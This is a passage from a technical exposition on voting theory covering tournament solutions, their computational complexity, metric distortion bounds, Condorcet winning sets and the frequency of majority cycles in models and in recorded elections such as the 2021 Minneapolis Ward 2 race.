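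Two of the six are called readers. One reader loses to the whole inner tournament, so its dominators include all of it. The other beats the alternatives that stand for the variable and loses to the rest, so its dominators include the inner tournament without those alternatives. Finding the serious challengers of the two readers requires solving the inner tournament once with the variable true and once with it false. The results determine which arrows exist. For the quantifier "there is", the designated alternative has two paths back to the root, one through each reader, and either is enough. For "for every", it has one path, which depends on both results.

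Inside all the quantifiers, each clause has a group of six alternatives that tests whether the clause is true. A formula with three variables and two clauses becomes a tournament on 32 alternatives. The tournament's size is proportional to the formula's length, while each added variable doubles the number of possible truth assignments.

In these tournaments, every subset of the alternatives has a unique minimal retentive set, so the difficulty does not come from competing retentive sets, the phenomenon that refuted Schwartz's conjecture. Dickey and Terzoglou prove uniqueness for any tournament in which at least one alternative has four or fewer dominators. Two minimal retentive sets would have no member in common, and each would have to contain at least two dominators of every alternative outside it. An alternative with so few dominators leaves only a few possible arrangements, and the proof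 rules out each one.

Under the same condition, finding a winner takes on the order of m² steps. In the hard tournaments, every subset contains an alternative with at most three dominators in that subset, so one winner can be found quickly even though deciding whether a given alternative is a winner is PSPACE-complete. Starting from that winner, all t winners can be found in about 2ᵗm² steps by repeatedly adding serious challengers. This is fast when there are few winners, so the difficulty must come from large winner sets. If every subset contains an alternative with at most one dominator in that subset, finding all the winners takes only on the order of m² steps, but with two dominators the problem is already NP-hard. It is still unknown whether a winner can be found quickly in every tournament.

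Stable Voting considers pairs of candidates in order of margin, largest first, and elects a candidate who would win if some opponent were removed. In *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (July 2026), Dickey, Psomas and Terzoglou proved that determining the winner is PSPACE-complete. In practice, computers can handle about 25 to 30 candidates. The paper also gives a 15-candidate example for a simpler version of the rule, in which a candidate who beats ten opponents loses to one who beats only one.

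### When each comparison has a price

The discussion so far has treated the majority graph as known from the start. If each comparison requires a poll or a clinical trial, the number of comparisons may matter more than computing time. Finding a Condorcet winner among m alternatives, or establishing that there is none, takes 2m − ⌊log₂ m⌋ − 2 comparisons in the worst case. With 100 alternatives, that is 192 of the 4,950 possible comparisons.

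Without a Condorcet winner, few comparisons can be saved in the worst case. Dey (2018), in *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, showed that Copeland's and Slater's rules can require every comparison. Suppose m is odd and the results so far fit a tournament in which the alternatives stand in a circle and each beats the next (m − 1)/2. If all the results fit, every alternative wins under both rules. But if u beats v in this tournament and the actual result is the reverse, u no longer wins under either rule. So if only the comparison between u and v remains, it must be made to determine whether u wins. For the uncovered set, the Banks set, the bipartisan set and the top cycle, Dey proved that the worst case still requires some fixed share of all comparisons. Far fewer are needed if the top cycle is small. When it has at most k members, for some fixed k, on the order of m log m comparisons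 are enough for all these rules.

In *Quantum Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, Arora and Kumar (2026) ask how far a quantum computer could reduce the number of queries by querying many comparisons in superposition. The table gives orders of growth, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Task | Ordinary queries | Quantum queries |
|---|---|---|
| Find the Condorcet winner, if any | m | m^½ |
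| Find one uncovered alternative | between m^4/3 and m^3/2 | m^½ |
| Find one Copeland winner | m² | m^3/2 |
| Find the top cycle | m² | m |
| Find the uncovered set | m² | between m^3/2 and m² |
| Find all Copeland winners | m² | m² |

Computing the top cycle, the uncovered set or the set of Copeland winners takes equally many ordinary queries. The number of quantum queries is lowest for the top cycle, which contains the other two sets, and highest for the set of Copeland winners, which is contained in both. For elections, these bounds are of only theoretical interest, because counting the ballots reveals all the comparisons at once. The bounds for ordinary queries are more relevant to drug trials and other settings where comparisons are costly.

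### Short proofs that an alternative won or lost

Even when the whole graph is known, voters may want a short explanation of the result. Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025), in *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports*, look for the fewest comparisons that guarantee that a candidate wins, whatever the other results are.

With m alternatives, proving that one of them is uncovered always takes at least m − 1 comparisons, and m − 1 well-chosen ones are enough. In the running example, four comparisons prove that c is uncovered: c beats d, c beats e, d beats a, and e beats b. Together they show that c reaches every other alternative in at most two steps. With fewer comparisons, some other alternative would have no recorded defeat and might be the Condorcet winner.

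Copeland's rule is easier to state than the uncovered set, but proving that an alternative wins under it can take many more comparisons. In the running example, four comparisons are enough to show that a wins. It beats b, c and e, which gives it three wins and each of them a defeat, and b beats d, so no alternative can have more than three wins. But if every alternative has the same number of wins, the proof has to include enough defeats of each rival to rule out its having more wins than the chosen alternative. In the worst case this takes (m − 1)⌊(m − 1)/2⌋ comparisons, which for 21 alternatives is 200 out of 210. Proving that one of the 21 is in the uncovered set takes only 20.

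Losers may want an explanation more than winners do. In *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026) show that m − 1 comparisons are also enough to prove that an alternative is covered. For e, four comparisons are enough: a beats e, d beats e, a beats b, and a beats c. Since e can beat only b and c, a beats everything that e beats. Under Copeland's rule, three comparisons are enough to prove that e loses. It loses to a, c and d, so it has at most one win, while the average among five alternatives is two, so some other alternative has more wins than e. Under this rule m comparisons are always enough, but Contet, Grandi and Mengin only conjecture that there is a fast way to find the smallest proof.

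Such a list proves that the rule was applied correctly, which is useful if people dispute a count or doubt the software. It does not show that the rule is good, so a proof that the minimal covering set excludes c is of little use to someone who thinks c deserves to win.

The bipartisan set and the minimal covering set satisfy the main axioms and can be computed quickly, as the next table shows. The last column gives how hard it is to decide whether a given alternative wins.

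| Solution | Winners in the example | Monotonic | Stable | Composition-consistent | Recognizing a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | a | yes | no | no | in P |
| Slater | a | yes | no | no | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Top cycle | a, b, c, d, e | yes | yes | no | in P |
| Uncovered set | a, b, c, d | yes | no | yes | in P |
| Banks set | a, b, c, d | yes | no | yes | NP-complete |
| Minimal covering set | a, b, d | yes | yes | yes | in P |
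| Bipartisan set | a, b, d | yes | yes | yes | in P |
| Minimal extending set | a, b, d | no | no | yes | NP-hard |
| Tournament equilibrium set | a, b, d | no | no | yes | PSPACE-complete |

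## What is lost by seeing only majorities

Suppose 100 voters rank three candidates, and 30 submit the ballot A B C, 25 submit B C A, 30 submit C A B and 15 submit C B A. Then A beats B by 60–40, B beats C by 55–45, and C beats A by 70–30. A neutral rule that depends only on the majority graph must declare a three-way tie, although C has the largest victory, the narrowest defeat and the most first places.

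### Rules that use margins

*Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) proposes a rule that breaks such ties. In each majority cycle, the rule marks the victory with the smallest margin, or all of them if several are equal. Once it has checked every cycle, it discards the marked victories and elects every candidate left undefeated. In the example, it discards B's victory over C and elects C. Someone always wins, because any cycle among the remaining victories would include one with the smallest margin, which the rule would already have discarded.

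In the running example with five alternatives, all ten margins are 1 and every arc lies on a cycle, so Split Cycle discards all ten victories and elects all five alternatives, including e, which a covers. In the second set of ballots for the same graph, all three voters prefer a to e. The margin of a over e is then 3 while every other margin is still 1, so Split Cycle keeps this victory and elects only a, b, c and d. A majoritarian rule that respects unanimous preferences has to reject e in both cases, whereas Split Cycle rejects it only when the voters are unanimous. Split Cycle also satisfies expansion, so it has both properties that single out the uncovered set among tournament solutions.

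Two older rules use margins differently. Ranked pairs goes through the victories from largest to smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. In the three-candidate example, it keeps C over A and A over B, skips B over C, and elects C. Schulze's rule compares chains of victories by their weakest link. C's chain to B through A has a weakest link of 60 votes, while B's direct victory over C has 55, so C finishes ahead of B. C finishes ahead of A because its direct victory over A has 70 votes, while A's chain to C through B has a weakest link of 55.

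With more candidates, the three rules can disagree. Every winner under ranked pairs or Schulze's rule also wins under Split Cycle, which may elect others too. Schulze's rule can eliminate a candidate y because of a chain from x to y, even if x does not beat y. Holliday and Pacuit find this hard to justify to y's supporters. They also object that under both ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, a candidate x who would win without y can lose when y runs, even though a majority prefers x to y. In their simulations with seven candidates, this problem occurred in more than half of the profiles where Schulze's rule elected fewer candidates than Split Cycle.

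One objection to relying on margins is that they don't measure how much voters care. If the 55 voters who prefer B to C care intensely, and the 70 who prefer C to A barely care, B's victory may be the wrong one to discard. Margins also make the result sensitive to small changes. Suppose six of the C A B voters submit C B A instead. A still beats B, but only by 54–46, which is now the smallest victory, so all three rules now elect B. Six voters who rank C first have made C lose by reordering A and B. The majority graph is unchanged, so a majoritarian rule would give the same result as before.

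### Measuring the loss with distances

To measure what a rule loses by ignoring margins, we need a standard for how good an outcome is. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl (2015) proposed one based on distance in *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*. Voters and alternatives are points in a space, and the distance d(v, x) between voter v and alternative x measures how bad it is for v if x wins. Each voter ranks the alternatives from nearest to farthest, breaking ties either way. The distances can be any that satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

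The social cost SC(x) is the sum of d(v, x) over all voters. The voting rule sees ballots but no distances. Its metric distortion is the largest possible value of

SC(winner) / SC(best alternative),

over all ballots and all distances consistent with them.

Even with full rankings, no deterministic rule can guarantee that the winner's average distance from the voters is less than 3 times the smallest average distance among the alternatives. Suppose half of the voters prefer x to y, half prefer y to x, and the rule picks x. The voters who prefer y may be located at y, at distance 2 from x, while the others are halfway between x and y, at distance 1 from both. The average distance is then 1.5 to x and 0.5 to y, a ratio of 3.

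An uncovered winner always has a social cost at most five times the minimum. Let x be uncovered, let y be the alternative with the lowest social cost, and let D be the distance between them. With n voters, the triangle inequality gives

SC(x) ≤ SC(y) + nD.

It is therefore enough to show that the voters' average distance from y is at least D/4, because then nD ≤ 4 SC(y).

Suppose first that x beats y. At least half of the voters are no farther from x than from y, so each of them is at least D/2 from y, and the average is at least D/4. (In this case a more careful count gives a bound of 3, since these voters lose nothing if x wins instead of y.)

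If x does not beat y, the two-step principle provides some z such that x beats z and z beats y. Let E be the distance between z and y. At least half of the voters prefer z to y, and each of them is at least E/2 from y. If E ≥ D, the average is again at least D/4. If E < D, we need to consider four groups:

| Voter's preferences | Distance from y is at least |
|---|---|
| x above y | D/2 |
| y above x above z | (D − E)/2 |
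| z above y above x | E/2 |
| y above z above x | 0 |

The second row holds because d(v, x) is at least D − d(v, y), while d(v, z) is at most d(v, y) + E, and these voters are no farther from x than from z. Let p, q and r be the shares of voters in the first three rows. Everyone who prefers x to z is in the first or second row, so p + q ≥ 1/2. Everyone who prefers z to y is in the first or third, so p + r ≥ 1/2. The average distance from y is therefore at least

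pD/2 + q(D − E)/2 + rE/2 = (p + q)(D − E)/2 + (p + r)E/2 ≥ D/4.

This proves the bound of 5 for every rule that chooses from the uncovered set. Anshelevich and colleagues note that these rules include Copeland's rule, the Banks set, the minimal covering set, the bipartisan set and the tournament equilibrium set.

### A cycle that costs a factor of five

Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala (2016), in *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules*, point out that a three-cycle rules out a better guarantee for deterministic majoritarian rules. The graph gives such a rule no way to tell the three alternatives apart, so any of them could be the most expensive. Whichever one the rule picks, call it x, and let x beat z, z beat y, and y beat x. The following ballots and distances fit this graph:

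| Voters | Ballot | Distance to x | Distance to y | Distance to z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | y x z | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 50 | z y x | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | x z y | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Social cost | | 252 | 52 | 152 |

The winner x has 4.85 times the social cost of y, and the ratio approaches 5 as the two large groups grow. In pairwise votes, x beats z and z beats y by just 51–50, while y beats x by 100–1. The rule mistakenly chooses x because it treats all three victories alike, whatever their margins.

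A lottery that gives each alternative a one-third chance has an expected cost of 152, or 2.92 times the minimum. In general, a majoritarian rule can draw its winner from the optimal lottery of the majority game, in which two parties compete for a majority. Frank and Lederer (2024) proved in *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* that this method guarantees a distortion of at most 4, and that no randomized majoritarian rule can guarantee less when the number of alternatives is unlimited.

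### How much margins help

Anshelevich and colleagues conjectured that ranked pairs has a distortion of 3, and proved this for majority graphs whose longest cycle has at most four alternatives. Goel and colleagues disproved the general conjecture with an example of n + 2 voters and 2n + 1 candidates, in which each candidate beats the next by n + 1 votes to 1. These are the largest victories, so ranked pairs keeps them all and elects the first candidate. But the last candidate beats the first by n votes to 2, and the first candidate's social cost approaches five times the last one's as n grows. Schulze's rule also elects the first candidate. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020) describes a later proof that the distortion of both rules grows as the square root of the number of candidates. A rule that uses margins can therefore have a worse distortion guarantee than one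 that ignores them.

Munagala and Wang (2019), in *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules*, got below 5 by adding thresholds to the two-step principle. Let λ be a number between 1/2 and 1. An alternative x is in the weighted uncovered set if, for every rival y, one of these conditions holds:

- At least a share 1 − λ of the voters prefer x to y.
- For some z, at least a share 1 − λ prefer x to z and at least a share λ prefer z to y.

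With λ = 1/2, this is the ordinary uncovered set. A direct victory then gives a distortion bound of 3 and the two-step case gives 5, so the direct condition can be weakened and the two-step condition strengthened to lower the larger bound. For general λ, the direct condition gives a bound of 1 + 2λ/(1 − λ), and the two-step argument gives the larger of this and 1 + 2/λ. The two expressions are equal when λ² + λ = 1. This gives λ ≈ 0.618 and a distortion of at most 2 + √5, or about 4.236.

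The set is never empty. If it were, every alternative would fail against some other, and following these failures would lead to a cycle x₁, x₂, …, xₖ in which each member fails against the next and xₖ fails against x₁. The share of voters who prefer x₁ to x₂ is then less than 1 − λ, while the share who prefer x₁ to xₖ is more than λ. So the cycle has consecutive members xⱼ and xⱼ₊₁ such that the share who prefer x₁ to xⱼ is at most λ and the share who prefer x₁ to xⱼ₊₁ is more than λ. At least 1 − λ of the voters therefore prefer xⱼ to x₁, so xⱼ passes against xⱼ₊₁ by way of x₁, which contradicts the assumption that xⱼ fails against xⱼ₊₁.

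In the opening example, the thresholds are 38.2% and 61.8%. B passes against A directly with 40%, and C passes against B with 45%. A fails against C because only 30% prefer A to C, and the 55% who prefer B to C are too few for a chain through B. The rule therefore narrows the three-way tie to B and C. In the running example, every majority is two thirds, so the rule gives the same result as the ordinary uncovered set.

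Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond*, reduced the bound to 3.9312 with the Unblanketed Set. Their rule compares x with a rival y through a proxy, which is either y itself or an alternative that a large majority prefers to y. The comparison may involve one further alternative. They also used a five-candidate cycle with unequal margins of victory to prove that no deterministic margin-based rule can guarantee a distortion below 3.1128. The unequal margins matter because Munagala and Wang had shown that every candidate has a distortion of at most 3 when some rotation of all the candidates preserves the pairwise counts.

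In August 2026, Lin and Wang narrowed the gap from both sides in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*. Their rule allows longer chains. Write w(u, v) for the share of voters who prefer u to v. To test x against y, choose a proxy k, which is either y itself or an alternative other than x with w(y, x) ≤ √2 · w(k, y). Then start at x and move from any u to any v for which

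w(v, x) ≤ √2 · w(u, k).

An alternative x passes against y if some sequence of moves reaches k. At least one alternative always passes against all the others. Its social cost is at most 1 + 2√2 (about 3.8284) times the minimum, however long the chains are. For five or six alternatives, a computer-assisted proof lowers this bound to 3.3346 by replacing √2 with a smaller number. A bound of 3 was already known to be achievable for up to four alternatives.

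In the opening example, A can be compared with C by using C itself as the proxy. The move from A to B is allowed because w(B, A) = 0.40 and √2 · w(A, C) is about 0.42. The move from B to C is allowed because w(C, A) = 0.70 and √2 · w(B, C) is about 0.78. A therefore passes against C, even though it loses to C 70–30. All three candidates pass every test here, so the choice depends on the tie-break. The weighted uncovered set has a weaker guarantee, but it does exclude A.

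Lin and Wang prove their lower bound of 3.1828 using 17 candidates. For each candidate, they construct ballots and distances that make its social cost at least 3.1828 times the minimum. All 17 sets of ballots have the same pairwise counts, so a deterministic margin-based rule must choose the same winner in every construction, including the one where that winner has this high social cost.

The next table gives the best possible distortion for each kind of information, or the range in which it lies.

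| What the rule sees | Without randomization | With randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Majority graph | 5 | 4 |
| Sizes of the pairwise majorities | 3.1828 to 3.8284 | 3 |
| Full rankings | 3 | 2.1126 to 2.1248 |

*Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* gave the first deterministic rule that achieves a metric distortion of 3 with full rankings. Plurality-Veto, a later and simpler rule, also achieves 3. Each candidate starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first, and the voters take turns removing a point from their least favorite candidate who still has any. The last candidate with points wins. Frank and Lederer object that rules designed for low distortion often have few other merits. For example, the winner under Plurality-Veto can depend on the order in which the voters take their turns.

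Their experiments also suggest that the differences between rules are much smaller in typical elections. They generated some ballots from several random models, took others from real data, and looked for the worst distances consistent with each profile. Five randomized rules, including the lottery based on the majority graph, had similar average distortions, all well below their worst-case guarantees. If every ranking is equally likely and there are many voters and alternatives, the expected distortion of any reasonable randomized rule is close to 2.

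### What the distances leave out

Any set of ballots is consistent with some distances, so the metric assumption does not rule out cycles, but it does restrict how much voters can care. A voter who is nearly indifferent between x and y must be at least about half the distance between x and y from each of them, and so has a substantial cost whichever wins. This makes sense for the location of a fire station, but less sense for a new school if some voters have no children and don't mind where it goes. The proof of the bound of 5 depends on this restriction, because it uses voters' preferences to show that they are far from y. Without any restriction on costs, no deterministic rule has a finite distortion.

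The method also assumes that costs are comparable between people and that the goal is to minimize their sum. If the goal is instead to minimize the median voter's cost, Anshelevich and colleagues show that no deterministic rule can guarantee less than 5 times the minimum, even with full rankings. Copeland's rule achieves 5 using only the majority graph, so full rankings don't allow a deterministic rule to guarantee anything better. Goel and colleagues show that, for every k, Copeland's rule also keeps the total cost of the k worst-off voters within 5 times the minimum.

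Voters in the standard model always rank nearer alternatives first. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) instead assumes that they do so only with some probability, and derives separate bounds for Copeland's rule and the weighted uncovered set.

### Committees that no outsider beats

If a group can elect several people, it may avoid Condorcet's paradox. A Condorcet winning set is a committee such that, for every outsider, fewer than half of the voters prefer the outsider to every member. In the opening example, A and B form one, because only the 45 voters who rank C first prefer C to both. Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine introduced the idea in 2011 and asked how large such a committee has to be.

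The majority graph guarantees that a committee is a winning set only if every outsider loses to, or ties with, some member. To see why, suppose an outsider x beats all the members. Take a large, even number of voters. Half of them rank x first, then the committee, then everyone else. The other half rank everyone else first, then x, then the committee, with the order within each group reversed. The two halves cancel on every pair, except that all these voters prefer x to each member. Adding McGarvey's two voters for every arc then gives the intended majority graph, but almost everyone prefers x to every member of the committee.

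A simple procedure finds a committee such that every alternative outside it loses to at least one member. In any tournament, some alternative beats at least half of the others. The procedure adds that alternative to the committee, sets aside everything it beats, and repeats with the rest. With m alternatives, this takes at most about log₂ m steps, so ten members are enough for 1,000 alternatives.

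The logarithmic growth is unavoidable if the committee depends only on the graph. In the Paley tournament on seven alternatives, every two alternatives lose to a common third, so no committee of two is safe. If coin tosses decide the arcs among 1,000 alternatives, a given outsider beats all five members of a committee with probability 1/32, and the expected number of five-member committees that no outsider beats entirely is about 0.16. Because this is below 1, some tournament on 1,000 alternatives has no such committee and needs at least six members. The same argument gives tournaments that need arbitrarily large committees.

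Full ballots remove this dependence on the number of alternatives. Charikar, Vetta and colleagues proved in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) that every election has a winning set with at most six members. Song, Nguyen and Lin reduced this to five in *A few good choices* (2025). Every profile that produces the tournament on 1,000 alternatives therefore has a winning set of five, but no single set of five wins for all those profiles. Pairwise counts don't determine which sets win either. If 60 out of 100 voters prefer x to y, and 60 prefer x to z, the number who prefer x to both could be anywhere from 20 to 60.

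*An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. Given a lottery over the candidates, a voter's rating of a candidate is the probability that the voter prefers that candidate to one drawn from the lottery. For any t between 0 and 1, a fixed-point theorem guarantees a lottery under which at most a fraction 1 − t of the voters rate any one candidate above t.

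Now draw k candidates from this lottery. Say that a draw satisfies a voter if everyone the voter prefers to the drawn candidate has a rating above t. Each draw satisfies a given voter with probability at least 1 − t, so all k draws fail to do so with probability at most tᵏ. Some committee of at most k members therefore leaves at most a share tᵏ of the voters unsatisfied. A voter who prefers an outsider to the whole committee is either unsatisfied or gives the outsider a rating above t, so the share of such voters is at most

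1 − t + tᵏ.

For k = 5 and t ≈ 0.67, this is about 46.5%, less than half. For k = 4, the smallest value is about 53%, so this argument does not show that four members are enough. For k = 2, it is 75%, so there are always two candidates such that at most three quarters of the voters prefer any one outsider to both.

Two members are not always enough for a winning set. Suppose there are 15 candidates in three groups of five, and 15 voters, one for each combination of a group ranking (G₁ G₂ G₃, G₂ G₃ G₁ or G₃ G₁ G₂) and one of the five rotations of a fixed order within each group. If both committee members are in the same group, ten voters prefer every candidate in the preceding group to both. If one member is in G₁ and the other in G₂, the candidate just before the first member in G₁'s cyclic order is ahead of that member in four of the five rotations and ahead of G₂ in two of the three group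 rankings, so eight of the 15 voters prefer this candidate to both members. The other pairs of groups work the same way. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* reports a computer search which found that the smallest election that needs three members has six voters and six candidates.

Whether the worst case is three, four or five is still open (*Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond*, 2026). Four candidates are enough if voters and candidates are points in a plane and voters rank candidates by straight-line distance (*Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections*, 2026).

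A winning set may still represent people poorly, since a voter who likes one member of a five-member committee and detests the other four does not count as preferring an outsider to the whole committee. *A few good choices* also studies a stricter condition, where each voter compares the outsider with their t-th favorite committee member. For large t, the committee needs about 2t members to ensure that no more than half of the voters prefer any given outsider in this comparison.

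## How often cycles occur in models and in recorded elections

How much cycles matter in running elections depends on how often they occur, which researchers have estimated from both random and real ballots. Cycles are common in the random models, and the uncovered set of a large tournament includes almost every candidate. But public elections with published ranked ballots nearly always have a Condorcet winner.

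### Random rankings

The standard model is impartial culture, in which each voter independently picks a ranking and all rankings are equally likely. With three voters and three candidates, there are 6³ = 216 possible profiles. A cycle occurs only if the voters submit A B C, B C A and C A B, or the reverses of these rankings. There are six ways to assign each set of rankings to the voters, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6%, have a cycle.

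With many voters, the margins behave like normally distributed variables. A's margins over B and over C are correlated, because a voter who ranks A first or last among the three counts the same way in both comparisons. Only a voter who ranks A in the middle counts for A in one and against A in the other. The first case has probability 2/3 and the second 1/3, so the correlation is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation ρ are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Each of the three candidates therefore beats both others with probability 0.304, and the chance of a Condorcet winner is

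3 × (1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π)) ≈ 0.912.

The remaining 8.8% are cycles. Guilbaud first computed this value in 1952, and *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) lists the values for up to ten candidates. The table gives the chance that there is no Condorcet winner. The last column gives the chance if a separate coin toss decided each pair.

| Candidates | Three voters | Many voters | Coin toss for each pair |
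|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 25.1% | 69% |
| 6 | 20.2% | 31.5% | 81% |
| 8 | 27.1% | 41.5% | 94% |

If many voters rank ten candidates at random, the chance that no candidate beats every other by majority is 48.9%. Random rankings produce far fewer cycles than tossing a coin to decide each pair of candidates, because each voter's own ranking has no cycle.

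Harrison-Trainor conjectures that, under impartial culture, tournaments with a larger sum of squared win counts are more likely to occur, and has checked this for up to five candidates. By the earlier formula for counting three-cycles, each additional three-cycle lowers this sum by 2, so the conjecture implies that tournaments with fewer three-cycles are more likely. Harrison-Trainor also proves that no tournament's probability shrinks to zero as the number of voters grows, so cycles do not disappear in large electorates under this model.

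### Random tournaments

Other researchers leave out the voters and choose the direction of each arc by a coin toss. Saile and Suksompong (2018) review results for this model in *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*. Moon and Moser showed in 1962 that, as the number of alternatives grows, the top cycle almost always contains every alternative. Fey (2008) proved the same for the uncovered set and the Banks set, and Scott and Fey (2012) for the minimal covering set.

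A short calculation shows why two steps are nearly always enough. For y to cover x, y must beat x, which has probability 1/2. Also, none of the other m − 2 alternatives may lose to x and beat y. Each of them does so with probability 1/4, so all of them fail to with probability (3/4)^(m−2). With m(m − 1) ordered pairs, the expected number of pairs in which one alternative covers the other is

(m(m − 1)/2) × (3/4)^(m−2).

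This is about 1.07 for 20 alternatives and 0.001 for 50. So with 50 alternatives, the chance that the uncovered set excludes any alternative is at most about one in 800. The calculation doesn't apply to the Banks set or the minimal covering set, which are subsets of the uncovered set and need separate proofs.

These theorems describe large tournaments and are of little use for a ballot with five names. With five alternatives, the formula gives an average of 4.2 covering pairs, and the uncovered set contains all five alternatives in only 64 of the 1,024 tournaments.

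The bipartisan set is more selective. Fisher and Ryan showed in 1995 that it contains half of the alternatives on average, however many there are. This also follows from the earlier result that reversing all of x's comparisons always changes whether x is in the set. When fair coin tosses decide the comparisons, the original and reversed tournaments are equally likely, so each alternative has an even chance of being in the set.

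### When some alternatives are stronger than others

In most contests some alternatives are stronger than others, so Saile and Suksompong give each pair its own probabilities and require only that every alternative beats any other with probability at least p. They ask how small p has to be before the two sets start to exclude alternatives.

The size of the top cycle depends on how p, the probability that the weaker alternative wins a comparison, compares with 1/m, where m is the number of alternatives. If p = c/m, the strongest alternative wins all its comparisons with probability about e^(−c), in which case it is the only member of the top cycle. If p shrinks more slowly than 1/m as m grows, the top cycle almost always contains every alternative.

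The threshold for the uncovered set is much higher. A weak alternative may need two upsets to reach a strong one in two steps, and a given intermediate alternative provides both with probability p². The probability that every intermediate fails is about e^(−p²m). There are about m² pairs, so this probability must be smaller than 1/m², which requires p to exceed √(2 ln m / m). Saile and Suksompong prove that above this level the uncovered set almost always contains every alternative. They also prove that if the alternatives are ranked by strength and upsets have probability at most 0.6√(ln m / m), the set almost always excludes at least one.

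For 1,000 alternatives, these two levels are 11.8% and 5.0%, while 1/m is 0.1%. So if every upset has a 3% chance, the uncovered set almost certainly excludes at least one alternative, while the top cycle almost certainly includes all of them. In simulations with up to 1,000 alternatives, the uncovered set contained every alternative in almost all tournaments at the higher level and in almost none at the lower one. Saile and Suksompong also simulated a model in which the favorite's chance of winning rises with the gap in strength. Even when the strongest alternative was certain to beat the weakest, both sets came to include every alternative as the tournaments grew.

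All these models decide each pair independently, unlike real elections, where voters rank the alternatives. But for a solution to exclude many alternatives, voters must also agree to some extent. Bell proved in 1981 that when many voters rank the alternatives at random, the top cycle still almost always contains all of them once there are enough alternatives. Brandt and Seedig tested eleven tournament solutions on real data and on several random models, including some in which voters tend to resemble one another. According to Saile and Suksompong's summary, most of the solutions excluded far more alternatives than the theorems about coin tosses suggest.

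### Four collections of ballots

In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) gathered four collections of ranked ballots to test a new voting rule and counted how many of the elections had a Condorcet winner. The largest collection comes from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website for ranked polls. The American collection has 510 public elections from 2004 to 2024 and 28 officer elections of the American Psychological Association. The Scottish collection covers local council elections, and the Australian one covers elections for mayors and state legislators.

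The last column of the table gives the share of elections without a Condorcet winner under impartial culture, with many voters and each collection's average number of candidates. This is only a rough comparison, since the number of candidates varies within each collection. The averages for the online polls include only the polls with a Condorcet winner.

| Collection | Elections | Average candidates | Average ballots | No Condorcet winner | Impartial culture |
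|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 26.4% | 45% |
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 0.4% | 25% |
| Scotland | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 1.3% | 37% |
| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0% | 32% |

The American figure represents two elections and the Scottish figure 14. Easy cases could explain these low counts, since a candidate with more than half of the first-place votes is automatically the Condorcet winner. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) exclude elections with such a majority in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*. Of the 182 elections they studied, 181 still had a Condorcet winner.

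### Ties or cycles

An election can lack a Condorcet winner without having a cycle, because a candidate whom nobody beats may still tie with a rival. The 26.4% for the online polls includes both ties and cycles. Ties are common in small polls. If an even number n of voters choose between two options by coin toss, the probability of a tie is about 0.8/√n, which is 14% for 30 voters and 1% for 5,000.

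To tell whether a cycle or a tie has prevented a strict Condorcet winner, we can look for a weak one, meaning an alternative that beats or ties with every other. If there isn't one, every alternative loses to some other, so following the defeats from one alternative to the next must lead into a cycle. If there is a weak Condorcet winner but no strict one, the cause is a tie, though there may still be cycles among the other alternatives.

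*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2023) reports both numbers. Most of its "voters" are things such as stages of the Tour de France, weekly tennis rankings, daily music charts, and indicators of the quality of life in different cities, rather than people. To make the data comparable, Boehmer and Schaar removed voters and candidates until every remaining voter ranked every remaining candidate. They then drew 500 elections, each with 15 candidates and 30 votes, from each of 12 datasets.

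| | Strict Condorcet winner | Only a weak one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All elections | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| City indicators | 37% | 28% | 35% |

So ties account for more than half of the missing winners, and only 6% of the elections lack a winner because of a cycle. These elections have 15 candidates, and under impartial culture more than half of such elections would have no winner. The city indicators are the exception, because rankings of cities by different measures of the quality of life need not resemble one another. In the datasets with the most similar votes, about 96% of the elections have a strict Condorcet winner.

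The split between ties and cycles depends on the number of votes. Any pair can tie with 30 votes, but none can with 31 strict rankings. Because the online polls vary in size, it would be wrong to apply the same proportions to them.

### A cycle in Minneapolis

The one election without a Condorcet winner in Graham-Squire and McCune's data is the 2021 city council race in Ward 2 of Minneapolis. The candidates were Yusra Arab, Cam Gordon, Robin Wonsley Worlobah, Tom Anderson and Guy Gaskin. Graham-Squire and McCune give the ballots after removing Anderson and Gaskin:

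| First choice | Then Arab | Then Gordon | Then Worlobah | Nobody else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | – | 908 | 756 | 1,572 |
| Gordon | 801 | – | 1,177 | 822 |
| Worlobah | 1,088 | 1,299 | – | 492 |

A voter who ranks only some of the candidates counts as preferring them to the others and as indifferent among the others. All 3,236 voters in the first row therefore prefer Arab to Gordon, as do the 1,088 who rank Worlobah first and Arab second, which makes 4,324. The other comparisons work the same way:

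| Result | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
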